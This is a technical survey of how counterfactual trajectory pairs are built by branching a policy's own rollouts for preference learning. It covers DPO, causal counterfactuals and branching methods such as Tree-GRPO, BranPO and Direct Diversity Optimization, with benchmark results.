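# Generating counterfactual trajectory pairs from a policy's own rollouts for preference learning

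## Preference pairs, rollouts and the meaning of counterfactual

Preference learning trains an agent from judgements that one course of action is better than another, instead of from a numerical reward written by a designer. The agent may be a program that moves a simulated body, a robot, or a language model that answers questions and operates software. Judgements take time and money to collect, and ordinary experience supplies few comparisons that isolate a single decision. Researchers therefore create more comparisons by taking a record of what the agent did, producing a version in which it did something else, and having a person or a program judge which is better. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, which compares what happened with what could have happened from the same situation.

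### Policies, trajectories and rollouts

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated household robots, and one of its tasks is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. The robot has to take a peach from the fridge and put it on a plate, which is dirty. To do this safely, it has to wipe the plate before putting the peach on it and close the fridge afterwards, but nothing stops the robot from skipping both steps.

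The state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the peach is, whether the fridge is open and whether the plate is clean. The robot's observation is the part of the state it sees, through a camera image. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action from what it has observed. Most policies are probabilistic, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is a sequence of states (or observations) and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T)$, and a segment is a short stretch of one. A rollout is one run of a policy in an environment, or the record of that run. Two possible rollouts of the peach task are "open fridge, wipe plate, place peach, close fridge, stop" and "open fridge, place peach, stop".

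Suppose the robot wipes the plate in one run out of twenty. The state "plate clean, peach not yet on it" then comes up in 5 per cent of runs, and the robot gets little practice in what to do next from there. The visitation distribution records such frequencies, that is, how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

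Here $T$ is the number of steps in a run, and $P(\cdot \mid \pi)$ is the probability of an event when $\pi$ is in control. Training changes the policy and therefore this distribution. Data are on-policy if they come from the policy currently being trained, and off-policy if they come from any other source, including an earlier version of the same policy.

### From comparisons to a training signal

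A preference pair consists of two trajectories, segments or actions and a label marking the better one. The now standard way of using such pairs with large neural networks goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The method runs three processes in parallel. The agent acts, stores its rollouts and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn a high score from a reward model, a network that scores behaviour. People watch two clips from those rollouts, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. The reward model learns to predict their choices. The program trains several reward models and chooses clips on which they disagree. People needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the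 agent did.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Let $R(\tau)$ be the score of trajectory $\tau$. The model assumes that

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Only the difference counts: adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

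Christiano and colleagues built the score of a segment by adding up a learned reward for every step, $\hat R(\tau) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$, and the hat marks an estimate. They fitted $\hat r$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\tau_1, \tau_2, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + \mu(2)\log \hat P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\Big]$$

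Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, $\hat P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability computed from the estimated scores, and $\mu$ is the label, written as two weights. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu(1) = 1$ and $\mu(2) = 0$. If the two clips looked equally good, both weights are one half, and pairs that the person could not compare are excluded. A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if $\hat P$ is 95 per cent for the clip the person chose, and 3.0 if it is 95 per cent for the other clip. Because people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the answer, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer was random.

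Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it for language models, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \rho_\theta(x, y_l)\big]\Big)$$

where $\rho_\theta(x, y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measures how much more probable training has made the answer $y$.

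Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of labelled pairs, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. For the robot, $x$ would be the instruction and everything observed and done so far, $y_w$ would be "wipe plate" and $y_l$ would be "place peach". Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with larger changes for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

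A short derivation explains why the two answers must share their starting point. DPO pursues the same aim as the reward-model method: a high score, less a penalty of $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference policy. The best policy for that aim is $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $r$ is the score and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives

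$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference because both answers respond to the same $x$. Two runs that began in different kitchens would have different constants, which would not cancel.

### Why recorded runs seldom give a clean comparison

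A log of ordinary robot behaviour rarely contains two answers to the same $x$. Once the robot has put the peach on the dirty plate, the environment does not return to the same context so that the robot can try the alternative, as Lee and colleagues point out. Data sets of recorded robot driving likewise contain only one executed path for each camera view.

The obvious substitute is to take a good run and a bad run of the same task and compare them whole. Yet two separate runs differ in many ways at once. In the safe run the robot may also have taken a longer route, opened the fridge later and closed it at the end, and the label attaches to all of this together. Applied to two such runs, a DPO-style comparison adds up

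$$\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid h_t^+)}{\pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid h_t^-)}$$

where $h_t$ is the context at step $t$, $y_t$ the robot's output there, and plus and minus mark the safe and the unsafe run. The contexts $h_t^+$ and $h_t^-$ soon have little to do with each other, and the wipe contributes one term among many.

A counterfactual pair fixes this because its two sides share a prefix up to a branch point and then continue separately. Before the branch point, the top and bottom of each fraction cancel, so those terms are zero. At the branch point, the term is $\log \pi_\theta(\text{wipe} \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{place} \mid h)$, which compares two actions in the same context $h$. The same cancellation happens in a reward model that adds up step rewards, so the label bears only on what came after the choice.

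Lee and colleagues compared the forms of supervision on IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks in which hazards arise from the robot's own actions. The untrained robot completed 3.1 per cent of tasks safely. Training on whole-trajectory pairs reduced this to zero, even when the runs in each pair were matched for task success. The robot completed 21.9 per cent of tasks safely after imitating safe runs, and 28.1 per cent after training on pairs that branched at the critical step. On the peach task, the robot trained on whole-trajectory pairs put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped, while the one trained by imitation wiped the plate but then kept placing the peach over and over. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the pair's form, because the branching pairs also used a different variant of the loss and safe actions elicited partly by hints from a second model. Imitation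 also came fairly close without using pairs. Still, the zero score for whole-trajectory pairs is consistent with the explanation that irrelevant differences between the runs obscure the training signal.

### Early work on paired runs

Learning from preferences between behaviours predates its use in large networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011, one led by Akrour and the other by Cheng and Fürnkranz. The second group compared actions by taking each one and then running the policy from there.

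In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli made a shared starting state part of the preference query. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, they showed an expert short runs of two policies from the same state and asked which run looked more like the desired behaviour. The learner used the answers to update a probability distribution over candidate policies. The method required a simulator that could run a given policy from any state for a given number of steps. Runs were ten steps long in two of the four test tasks and 300 in a bicycle simulation, where 300 steps amount to a few seconds of riding. The expert was a program that knew a good policy and answered with some noise, so the results do not show how well people would answer such queries.

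The learner recovered good policies on all four tasks, but starting both trajectories from the same state did not make every pair informative. In the task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley, the learner needed more than 500 randomly chosen pairs to match its performance with 50 selected pairs, because the two trajectories in a random pair often showed nearly identical behaviour. In the bicycle task, most positions led to a fall under any policy, so Wilson and colleagues had to start the runs close to balance, where the choice of action still made a visible difference.

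Christiano and colleagues modelled their comparisons closely on Wilson and colleagues' queries, but did not rely on a simulator that could start from any state, because a randomly chosen state in their high-dimensional environments would usually be unreachable in a real run. Instead, they cut segments from the agent's own rollouts, which generally began in different states. They acknowledged that this makes the answers harder to interpret, since a clip can look better simply because it starts in a better position, but their agents still learned. Counterfactual pairs combine the agent's actual history, which Christiano and colleagues used, with the common starting state of Wilson and colleagues' queries, in which both runs were hypothetical.

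### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for different things, and what a pair can prove depends on which one they mean. Some uses fall outside this subject, such as the one in *CRED* (2026), where the hypothetical is about which reward function is true, not which action the agent took. The question about the robot is always what would have happened if it had wiped the plate. We can write the environment as a function, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$, where $u_t$ stands for everything left to chance at step $t$, such as how the peach sits in the gripper or whether somebody walks past.

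One way to answer is to return to the same state, take the other action and sample everything after it again, with new values of $u_t$. The two answers to one prompt in DPO are also independent samples. The runs in such a pair differ by chance as well as in the action taken. If the robot wipes the plate and then happens to drop the peach, the label may count against wiping even though wiping didn't cause the drop. Chance differences average out over many reruns, so fresh samples can show that wiping leads to better results on average than not wiping, starting from this state and following this policy afterwards. They do not establish that the recorded run would have gone better if the robot had wiped the plate.

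That stronger claim uses "counterfactual" in its strict causal sense, where the rerun keeps the same random draws and changes only the action. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with Alice, who chose one of two job offers and regrets it. She can use what she has since learned to infer what the two companies were like, then work out how the other job would have gone in that same world. Their procedure likewise infers the random draws $u$ from what was observed, replaces the action, and computes the outcome with the same $u$. Because both runs share $u$, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes any difference in return, the total reward of a run, to the action alone.

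A simulator with a saved random seed can supply the shared draws directly. Without one, we have to assume a causal model, and the data can't determine which one is correct. Suppose the peach slips in one run out of ten, whether or not the robot wiped the plate. The same random draw might determine the grip in both cases, or each action might have its own draw. Both models predict the same records. But if the peach fell in a run where the robot didn't wipe the plate, the first model implies that it would certainly have fallen after a wipe too, while the second gives a probability of only 10 per cent. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Look Back* that an estimate of how to improve the policy on average is unbiased under any causal model that fits the environment, as long as the counterfactuals are exact for that model. The choice of model affects only the noise in this estimate, but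 it can change a conclusion about a single run.

In text generation, the randomness comes from sampling tokens (words or pieces of words). *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that stores the random numbers used to sample each token, changes something earlier in the text and generates again with the same numbers. The method uses the Gumbel-max model, a modelling choice that keeps the original token unless the change has made some other token more likely relative to it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) adds a way to infer the random numbers for existing text.

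Shared draws are attractive mainly because they can reduce noise. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two sides, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_1 - G_2) = \mathrm{Var}(G_1) + \mathrm{Var}(G_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_1, G_2)$$

so sharing helps when good luck for one side is also good luck for the other, which makes the covariance positive. It backfires when the same draw helps one action and hurts the other. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition for their setting, in which the agent compares $m$ runs from a state: sharing reduces noise if $\sigma_{\text{luck}} \ge (1 + \sqrt{m+4})\,\sigma_{\text{inter}}$. The first quantity is the spread in returns due to luck that affects all actions alike, the second the spread in how much an action's advantage depends on luck. With four runs, the common luck has to be nearly four times as large. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) likewise gives a counterexample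 to the general claim that pairing always helps, this time for language-model agents. There, a matching event in two runs receives the same draw, though earlier actions may already have changed what the draw leads to.

Kim and colleagues trained agents fifteen times with each method on the browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over randomly appearing obstacles. Agents trained with shared draws hit 3.3 per cent of obstacles, with a spread of 0.4 points across training runs, compared with 7.3 per cent and a spread of 14.2 points for those trained with fresh samples. Because the second spread is so large, the greater consistency with shared draws is more convincing than the difference in averages. The agents learned from returns, not preference labels, so we can only infer that preference pairs would benefit too.

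In its loosest use, "counterfactual" covers alternatives that were never run. *CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) rotated, lengthened or shortened the recorded paths of a driving robot. People saw the paths drawn over the camera image and chose the safer one, more than 1.1 million times. No robot drove the altered paths, so the labels record which path people judged safer, but not whether the robot could have followed it or whether a pedestrian would have stepped into its way. Policies trained on the labels did collide less on a real four-legged robot, so a pair can be useful for training without being evidence of what would have happened.

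Retrieval is closely related to editing. In *Counterfactual Transport Flows for Offline Conservative Trajectory Refinement*, Krieger, Zhao and colleagues (2026) match a poor trajectory with a similar one from the same data set that earned a higher return. Both trajectories really happened, but the better one comes from a separate run and may start in a different state. Krieger and colleagues say that they do not mean "counterfactual" in the formal causal sense, and that their pairs depend on the assumption that differences in outcome between neighbouring trajectories come mainly from decisions and not from unobserved variation. In the kitchen, retrieval might find a run in which a robot wiped a plate and did well. If that plate was cleaner to begin with, comparing the two runs would overstate the effect of wiping.

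## Branching a rollout from a shared state

The most direct way to make a counterfactual pair is to rerun the policy from a state that it actually reached. In its basic form, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the current policy $\pi$ on a task and record the states and actions.
2. Choose a branch point, step $t$ of the run.
3. Restore the state $s_t$.
4. Sample from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$ until an action $a'_t$ comes up that differs from the recorded action $a_t$.
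5. Take $a'_t$ and continue with the same policy until the task ends.
6. Score both continuations, for example by checking whether the task succeeded.
7. Store the shared prefix, the two continuations and a label for the better one, or drop the pair if the scores are equal.

Suppose the household robot opened the fridge, put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped. The program restores the state just after the fridge opened and samples the robot's next action until it gets one that wipes the plate. If the robot does this one time in twenty, step 4 takes twenty draws on average. Some methods therefore force the alternative action or get it from another model.

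Step 5 uses the same policy because the value of an action depends on what the agent does next. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The pair is noisy evidence about the sign of $Q^\pi(s_t, a'_t) - Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$. A robot that always drops the peach after handling a cloth does worse by wiping the plate, even though wiping is the right choice for a more skilful robot. If an expert took over at step 5, the label would depend on how well the expert does after each action.

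### Restoring the state

In a simulator, restoring a state means loading everything that affects what happens next: positions and velocities, the contents of closed containers, timers and, if both branches should have the same random events, the state of the random number generator. The observation is not enough, since a camera image of a closed fridge doesn't show whether the peach is inside. If the policy has memory, that must be restored too. Many simulators can save and load such a snapshot. In those that can't, the program can reset the task with the same random seed and replay the recorded actions up to the branch point, which works only if the same seed and actions always lead to the same state.

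In a text-only task, the state is the text so far, because a language model chooses each token from the tokens before it. To branch a rollout, the program copies the prompt and everything the model wrote up to the branch point, and the model continues from there. An agent that only looks things up is almost as easy to branch, because the search results are already in the text and searching doesn't change the outside world.

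Branching is harder when the agent's tools change the environment. If an agent has deleted a file, cutting its transcript back to before the deletion does not restore the file, so the agent would continue from a transcript that doesn't match the environment. The program can undo the change by loading a snapshot of the disk or database. It can also take a reverse action, such as cancelling a booking, though this may leave a fee or a confirmation message behind. A third option is to start a fresh copy of the environment and replay the recorded tool calls. The program then has to compare the new outputs with the recorded ones, because a call may return something different the second time, such as a changed price or order number. None of these methods can recall an email that has reached its recipient, so the agent needs a stand-in service for such actions during training.

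Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, skip a branch point if they cannot restore its state. They experimented only in environments that allow exact reconstruction, and they note that this excludes cases such as continuous control, random dynamics and irreversible side effects.

### Preference-based policy iteration

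In 2011, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, built a complete learning method on branching. The method starts from a set of sampled states. In each state $s$, a simulator tries every available action $a$, then follows the current policy $K$ times from the resulting state, for at most $T$ steps each time. The average gives an estimate of the action's value,

$$\tilde Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t r_t^{(k)}$$

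where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $r_t^{(k)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of the $k$-th rollout, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If a significance test finds that one action beats another, the program stores a preference for it in that state.

The learner then trains a small neural network for each pair of actions to predict which of the two is better in a given state, which requires $k(k-1)/2$ networks for $k$ actions. In a new state, the new policy chooses the action that wins a vote among the networks' predictions. The cycle then repeats with that policy.

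An older method used the same rollouts but stored an example only if one action significantly beat all the others. If a state has two equally good actions and one bad one, the older method stores no example, whereas the preference-based method learns that each good action beats the bad one.

Cheng and colleagues compared the older method with the preference-based one on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, with 3, 5, 9 or 17 levels of force to choose from. A pole policy counted as successful if it kept the pole up for more than 1,000 steps, and a car policy if it got out in fewer than 75. As the number of actions grew, a single clear winner became rarer, and the older method's best success rate fell while the preference-based method's stayed roughly constant. A third variant, which used only pairs that included a clear overall winner, also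 declined, so the benefit came from the comparisons between lower-ranked actions.

The researchers also tested comparing only two actions per state. With the same number of preferences, this variant produced about equally good policies but used more simulated steps. Running all five actions from one state takes five sets of rollouts and yields up to ten pairs, while collecting five pairs from five different states takes ten sets. Adding a third or fourth branch at an existing state therefore takes less simulation per pair than opening a new branch point for each pair.

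Cheng and colleagues' second case study used a simulation of cancer treatment. An earlier approach had assigned a reward of −60 to a patient's death, but they ranked pairs of treatments instead. A treatment that the patient survived beat one that the patient did not. If the patient survived both, one treatment beat the other only if neither its peak toxicity nor its final tumour size was higher. All other pairs stayed unranked. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the policy chose monthly doses for 200 new ones. No random mixture of the four constant doses could match or beat its trade-off between average toxicity and tumour size, although such a mixture could outperform choosing doses at random. The study shows that the method can learn without a numerical reward, but it learned only one of many possible trade-offs and the patients were simulated.

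Unlike the seven steps, this method tries every action instead of sampling from the policy, and its states need not come from the policy's rollouts. In the pole task, the states came from sequences of random actions. Cheng and colleagues noted that using states visited by the policy can speed up learning in some tasks but keep the learner from finding the best solution in others. They also said that requiring a simulator that can start from any given state is a strong assumption.

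In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the longer 2012 version, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues worked out the theory for partially ordered trajectories, where some pairs can't be ranked. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every trajectory $\sigma$, it is at least as likely to produce a trajectory at least as good as $\sigma$. Suppose D is the best outcome, A is the worst, and B and C can't be ranked against each other. A policy that produces A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10, 20, 20 and 50 per cent is better than one with probabilities of 40, 40, 10 and 10 per cent. It reaches "B or better" in 70 per cent of runs against 50, "C or better" in 70 against 20, and D in 50 against 10.

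They also used chess to show why judging an action differs from judging the position it leads to. A move can be excellent because it is the only one that avoids immediate defeat, even if the position afterwards is still poor. Someone who saw only that position would rate the move poorly, but comparing it with the other available moves would show that it was the best.

### Tree-GRPO: branches at random steps

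Language-model agents have too many possible actions to try them all, so they sample a few. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that answer questions with a search engine. Their method, Tree-GRPO, extends group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the agent several times on the same question and calculates an advantage for each run:

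$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of run $i$ and $G$ is the number of runs. Training makes the steps of a run more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In ordinary GRPO the runs are separate, and every step of a run receives the same advantage, whether or not that step helped.

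Tree-GRPO first makes $M$ full runs. From each it picks $N$ random steps, not counting the final answer, and lets the agent continue again from there. A step comprises a thought, a search and the result. After $L$ rounds of this, there are $M(LN+1)$ runs in $M$ trees. If a full run costs $B$, each of the $MLN$ branches costs half as much on average, so the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = MB + \frac{MLNB}{2}$$

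With $M=2$, $N=2$ and $L=1$, the agent completes six runs using as much compute as four separate runs. The method computes one advantage within each tree and another across all trees, and adds them.

Tree-GRPO does not store preference pairs, but Ji and colleagues derived a link to DPO applied to single steps. Assume that from a given step there are only two possible continuations, one that wins and earns 1 and one that loses and earns 0, with probabilities $p_w$ and $p_l = 1 - p_w$. The expected reward is then $p_w$. Since any rise in $p_w$ is an equal fall in $p_l$, we can write its gradient as

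$$\nabla p_w = p_w\, p_l\,\big(\nabla \log p_w - \nabla \log p_l\big)$$

If we leave out the reference policy, step-level DPO pushes the parameters along

$$\sigma\big(\beta\log p_l - \beta\log p_w\big)\,\big(\nabla \log p_w - \nabla \log p_l\big)$$

The bracket on the right is the same in both updates, so they move the policy in the same direction and differ only in their weight. If the agent wins 1 per cent of the time and $\beta = 1$, the weight is about 0.01 in the reinforcement-learning update and 0.99 in DPO. This is because in reinforcement learning the agent has to sample the rare win, while a DPO pair already contains it. The result explains why the two methods are similar, but it does not make them interchangeable, because real agents have countless possible continuations and a pair contains only one win and one loss.

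Branching helped most when rollouts were scarce. With a training budget of two full rollouts per question, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 14.9 per cent exact answers on questions that need several searches when the rollouts were separate, and 31.6 per cent when they formed a tree. With a budget of sixteen, it averaged 33.9 per cent with separate rollouts and up to 37.3 per cent with a tree.

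An ablation at a budget of four separates two sources of the gain. Training on separate runs reached 31.8 per cent. Tree-shaped sampling with advantages computed only across trees raised this to 33.8 per cent because it produced more runs. Adding the comparison within each tree raised it to 36.8 per cent. Training collapsed when it used only the comparison within trees, because the group average over three runs per tree was too unreliable.

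### BranPO: branches near the end

A random branch often ends the same way as the original run, so neither is preferred. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BranPO* that this becomes more common as tasks get longer, and that most of the effort should go to the last few steps. In a long search, the agent can recover from an early mistake by rewording its query, or waste good evidence by answering too soon.

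To test this, they took 1,000 questions from each of two data sets, cut the agent's run just before the final answer, and had the agent continue from that point 32 times. The share of questions with at least one correct continuation was 10 to 25 per cent higher than the share answered correctly by a single continuation. Some of those successes may be lucky guesses, since 32 attempts can't do worse than one. Still, changing only the last steps often changed the result.

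BranPO cuts a run at its last step, samples a new ending and keeps it only if the outcome is the opposite of the original. If the run failed or the question is hard for the agent, BranPO keeps going back a step and trying again until it finds an opposite outcome or uses up its budget. For a successful run on an easy question, it makes only one attempt. Each ending receives credit according to its own reward, and the shared prefix according to the average reward of its endings, so a prefix with one successful and one failed ending counts as half a success.

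Late branching introduces its own bias. If the evidence is incomplete at the branch point, the endings that succeed tend to search again, so the agent learns to keep searching even when it has enough evidence. Zhao and colleagues therefore look for successful runs that are longer than average and branch one step before the end. If a shorter ending also gives the correct answer, they exclude the unnecessary step from the update. Without this correction, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 54.6 to 53.7 on three test sets. Giving every run the same branching effort reduced it to 52.7.

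During training, the share of runs with opposite endings fell as the agent made fewer late mistakes, but it stayed above 20 per cent. For household tasks in a text game with up to 50 steps, going back one step at a time took too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues divided each run into four segments and branched only at their boundaries. The agent completed 93.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 77.6 per cent with ordinary GRPO and 90.8 per cent with GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps.

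### Skill or Skip: forcing both choices

Sampling may never produce the comparison that a designer cares about. In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wanted agents to learn when to call a skill, which is a stored procedure or set of instructions. A skill can look relevant and still distract the agent. When the researchers compared runs with and without access to skills, access improved the result in about 14 per cent of cases, worsened it in about 8 per cent and made no clear difference in the rest.

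Chen and colleagues copy the history at a decision point, then force one branch to call a skill and the other to skip it. Both branches run to the end. If only one succeeds, it is preferred. If both succeed, the shorter one is preferred, which teaches the agent to leave out unnecessary calls. If both fail, the pair is discarded. They train with DPO on only the agent's first few turns after the fork, because later turns have less to do with the decision. They also add pairs of whole successful and failed runs so that the agent still learns to reach the overall goal.

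On the household text game, an 8-billion-parameter model with this training completed 10.9 percentage points more tasks than the same model with skills but without the training. The gain over the model without skills was 7.8 points, so adding skills without the training had lowered the completion rate. Skill calls fell from 2.55 to 0.44 per task, and the share that ran without error rose from 70.9 to 100 per cent. On a benchmark of multi-turn function calls, success rose from 18.5 to 24.2 per cent while skill calls increased from 0.73 to 1.01 per task, so the training did more than teach agents to avoid skills.

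Some kinds of fork worked better alone than others. After one round of training on forks at the points where the agent had called a skill, the agent completed 80.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 75.0 per cent after training on pairs of whole runs. However, it now made 4.29 calls per task, and only 41.7 per cent of those calls ran properly.

### Direct Diversity Optimization: more than one good branch

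A preference pair must have one branch labeled as preferred, which is awkward when both succeed. For example, an agent shopping for a charger can search by brand or filter by price and buy the same item either way. If a method labels one route as preferred, or trains on only one, the policy may lose the ability to use the other and have no alternative when the first is blocked.

Ko and colleagues keep all successful branches as valid. They start from successful runs and choose up to five branch points in each, spread from early to late. At each one they restore the state, obtain up to three alternative actions and run each to the end. A successful branch beats a failed one through the usual DPO loss. For any two successful branches $i$ and $j$, they instead set a target for the odds between them:

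$$\frac{q(i)}{q(j)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $q(i)$ is the target share of branch $i$ among the successful branches, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)$ is its probability under the reference policy. Setting $\alpha = 1$ keeps the reference policy's proportions, and $\alpha = 0$ makes the shares equal. Ko and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$. If the reference policy splits its probability 80 to 20 between two successful branches, the target is about 67 to 33, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The training label for such a pair is the probability $\sigma(\beta m^*)$, where $m^*$ is the required change in the log-odds, here $\log 2 - \log 4$.

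Averaged over two puzzle and navigation games and a simulated web shop, the method had a success rate of 76 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for DPO on the same branches and 66 per cent before either was applied. The number of distinct successful strategies per attempt rose from 0.36 to 0.40 with the method and fell to 0.31 with DPO. When forced to take a different action midway through a successful run, agents trained with the method recovered in 75.2 per cent of cases, compared with 69.7 per cent for agents trained with DPO.

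The study also tests branching more cleanly than most. Ko and colleagues compared ordinary DPO training on pairs from restored states with the same training on an equal number of pairs from separately sampled runs. They paired the separate runs at the first point where they diverged. Branching gave a higher success rate than separate sampling in both games, at 84 versus 76 per cent in one and 94 versus 78 per cent in the other. One likely reason is that separate runs diverge early. Of their pairs, 79.3 per cent fell in the first fifth of the run, while 56.4 per cent of the pairs from restored states came from the second half.

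However, a 122-billion-parameter model generated the original runs, the alternative actions and the continuations, rather than the 1.7-billion-parameter policy being trained. The labels therefore record whether the large model could still succeed after an action, not whether the small one could. With a 35-billion-parameter expert instead, the success rate in the navigation game was 87 per cent rather than 92.

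### Matching states across separate attempts

Separate attempts sometimes reach the same state without any rewinding. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this for agents that fill in web forms. An automatic checker marks every step as a pass or a fail. The program then groups steps from all attempts by goal, web address and a fingerprint of the page's contents. If a group contains a passing step from one attempt and a failing step from another, their actions form a pair. For example, when the goal specifies high priority, selecting "High" is preferred to selecting "Low".

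Pairing steps from separate attempts that reach the same page doesn't require restoring a state or taking extra steps in the environment, but it yields pairs only where attempts overlap. It also treats two situations as the same if the pages match, even though one agent may have made an earlier mistake that the current page doesn't show. Judging the step itself, rather than the final outcome, makes these hidden differences less harmful.

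Verma's pipeline used Claude's attempts to train Qwen3.5-9B, so the data are off-policy. Verma considers them suitable for imitation and DPO but not for on-policy reinforcement learning. The matching rule could also be applied to the student's own attempts. Verma estimates that pairing whole trajectories lowers the success rate by about 6.5 per cent, but this figure comes from work on another method, TGPO, not from a test of these pairs.

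### Choosing the branch point

Tree-GRPO picks branch points at random, which requires no information about the run and gives every part of it a chance of being chosen. Ko and colleagues spread the points by depth, which guarantees that branches cover the whole run even when there are few of them. Branching late takes less compute and limits the number of choices that could explain a difference in outcome, but it cannot correct an earlier decision that had already made failure inevitable.

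Another rule is to branch where the policy is uncertain. Chen and colleagues measure this by the entropy of the next token,

$$H(h_t) = -\sum_v p(v \mid h_t)\log p(v \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history and $v$ runs over all tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 95 to 5 gives 0.20. At high entropy, a second sample is more likely to differ from the first. But the model may be hesitating between two wordings of the same search, in which case the new branch repeats the old decision. In support of the rule, Chen and colleagues show that entropy is higher after an agent calls a skill than after it skips one. This doesn't establish that uncertain points produce better pairs.

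Zhao and colleagues trained two models on the same long search tasks with each type of rule. The table gives the average F1 score on four test sets.

| Method | Branch point | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None, separate runs | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Tree-GRPO | Random | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| ARPO | Uncertain | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| AEPO | Uncertain | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| BranPO | Late | 55.6 | 59.8 |

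Branching at random or uncertain points brought almost no benefit here, and the smaller model did worse with it than with separate runs. BranPO also discards branches with unchanged outcomes, spends more effort on hard questions and corrects for unnecessary searches, so this result does not establish that late branching is the best rule. A fair test would change only the branch point. All these rules place branches without knowing which step decided the outcome, whereas SafeBranch tries to identify that step first.

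### What branching saves and what it loses

Suppose a full rollout takes 20 steps. Eight full rollouts take $8 \times 20 = 160$ steps. One full rollout plus seven branches after step 15 also yields eight endings to compare, but takes $20 + 7 \times 5 = 55$ steps, about a third as many. Branching after step 5 instead would take $20 + 7 \times 15 = 125$ steps.

The saving depends on how the program restores the state. If it has to replay the first 15 actions for every branch, the environment still executes 160 steps, although the policy chooses only 55 actions. Branching by replay is worthwhile if the policy is a large language model and the environment is fast, but not if the environment is the slow part.

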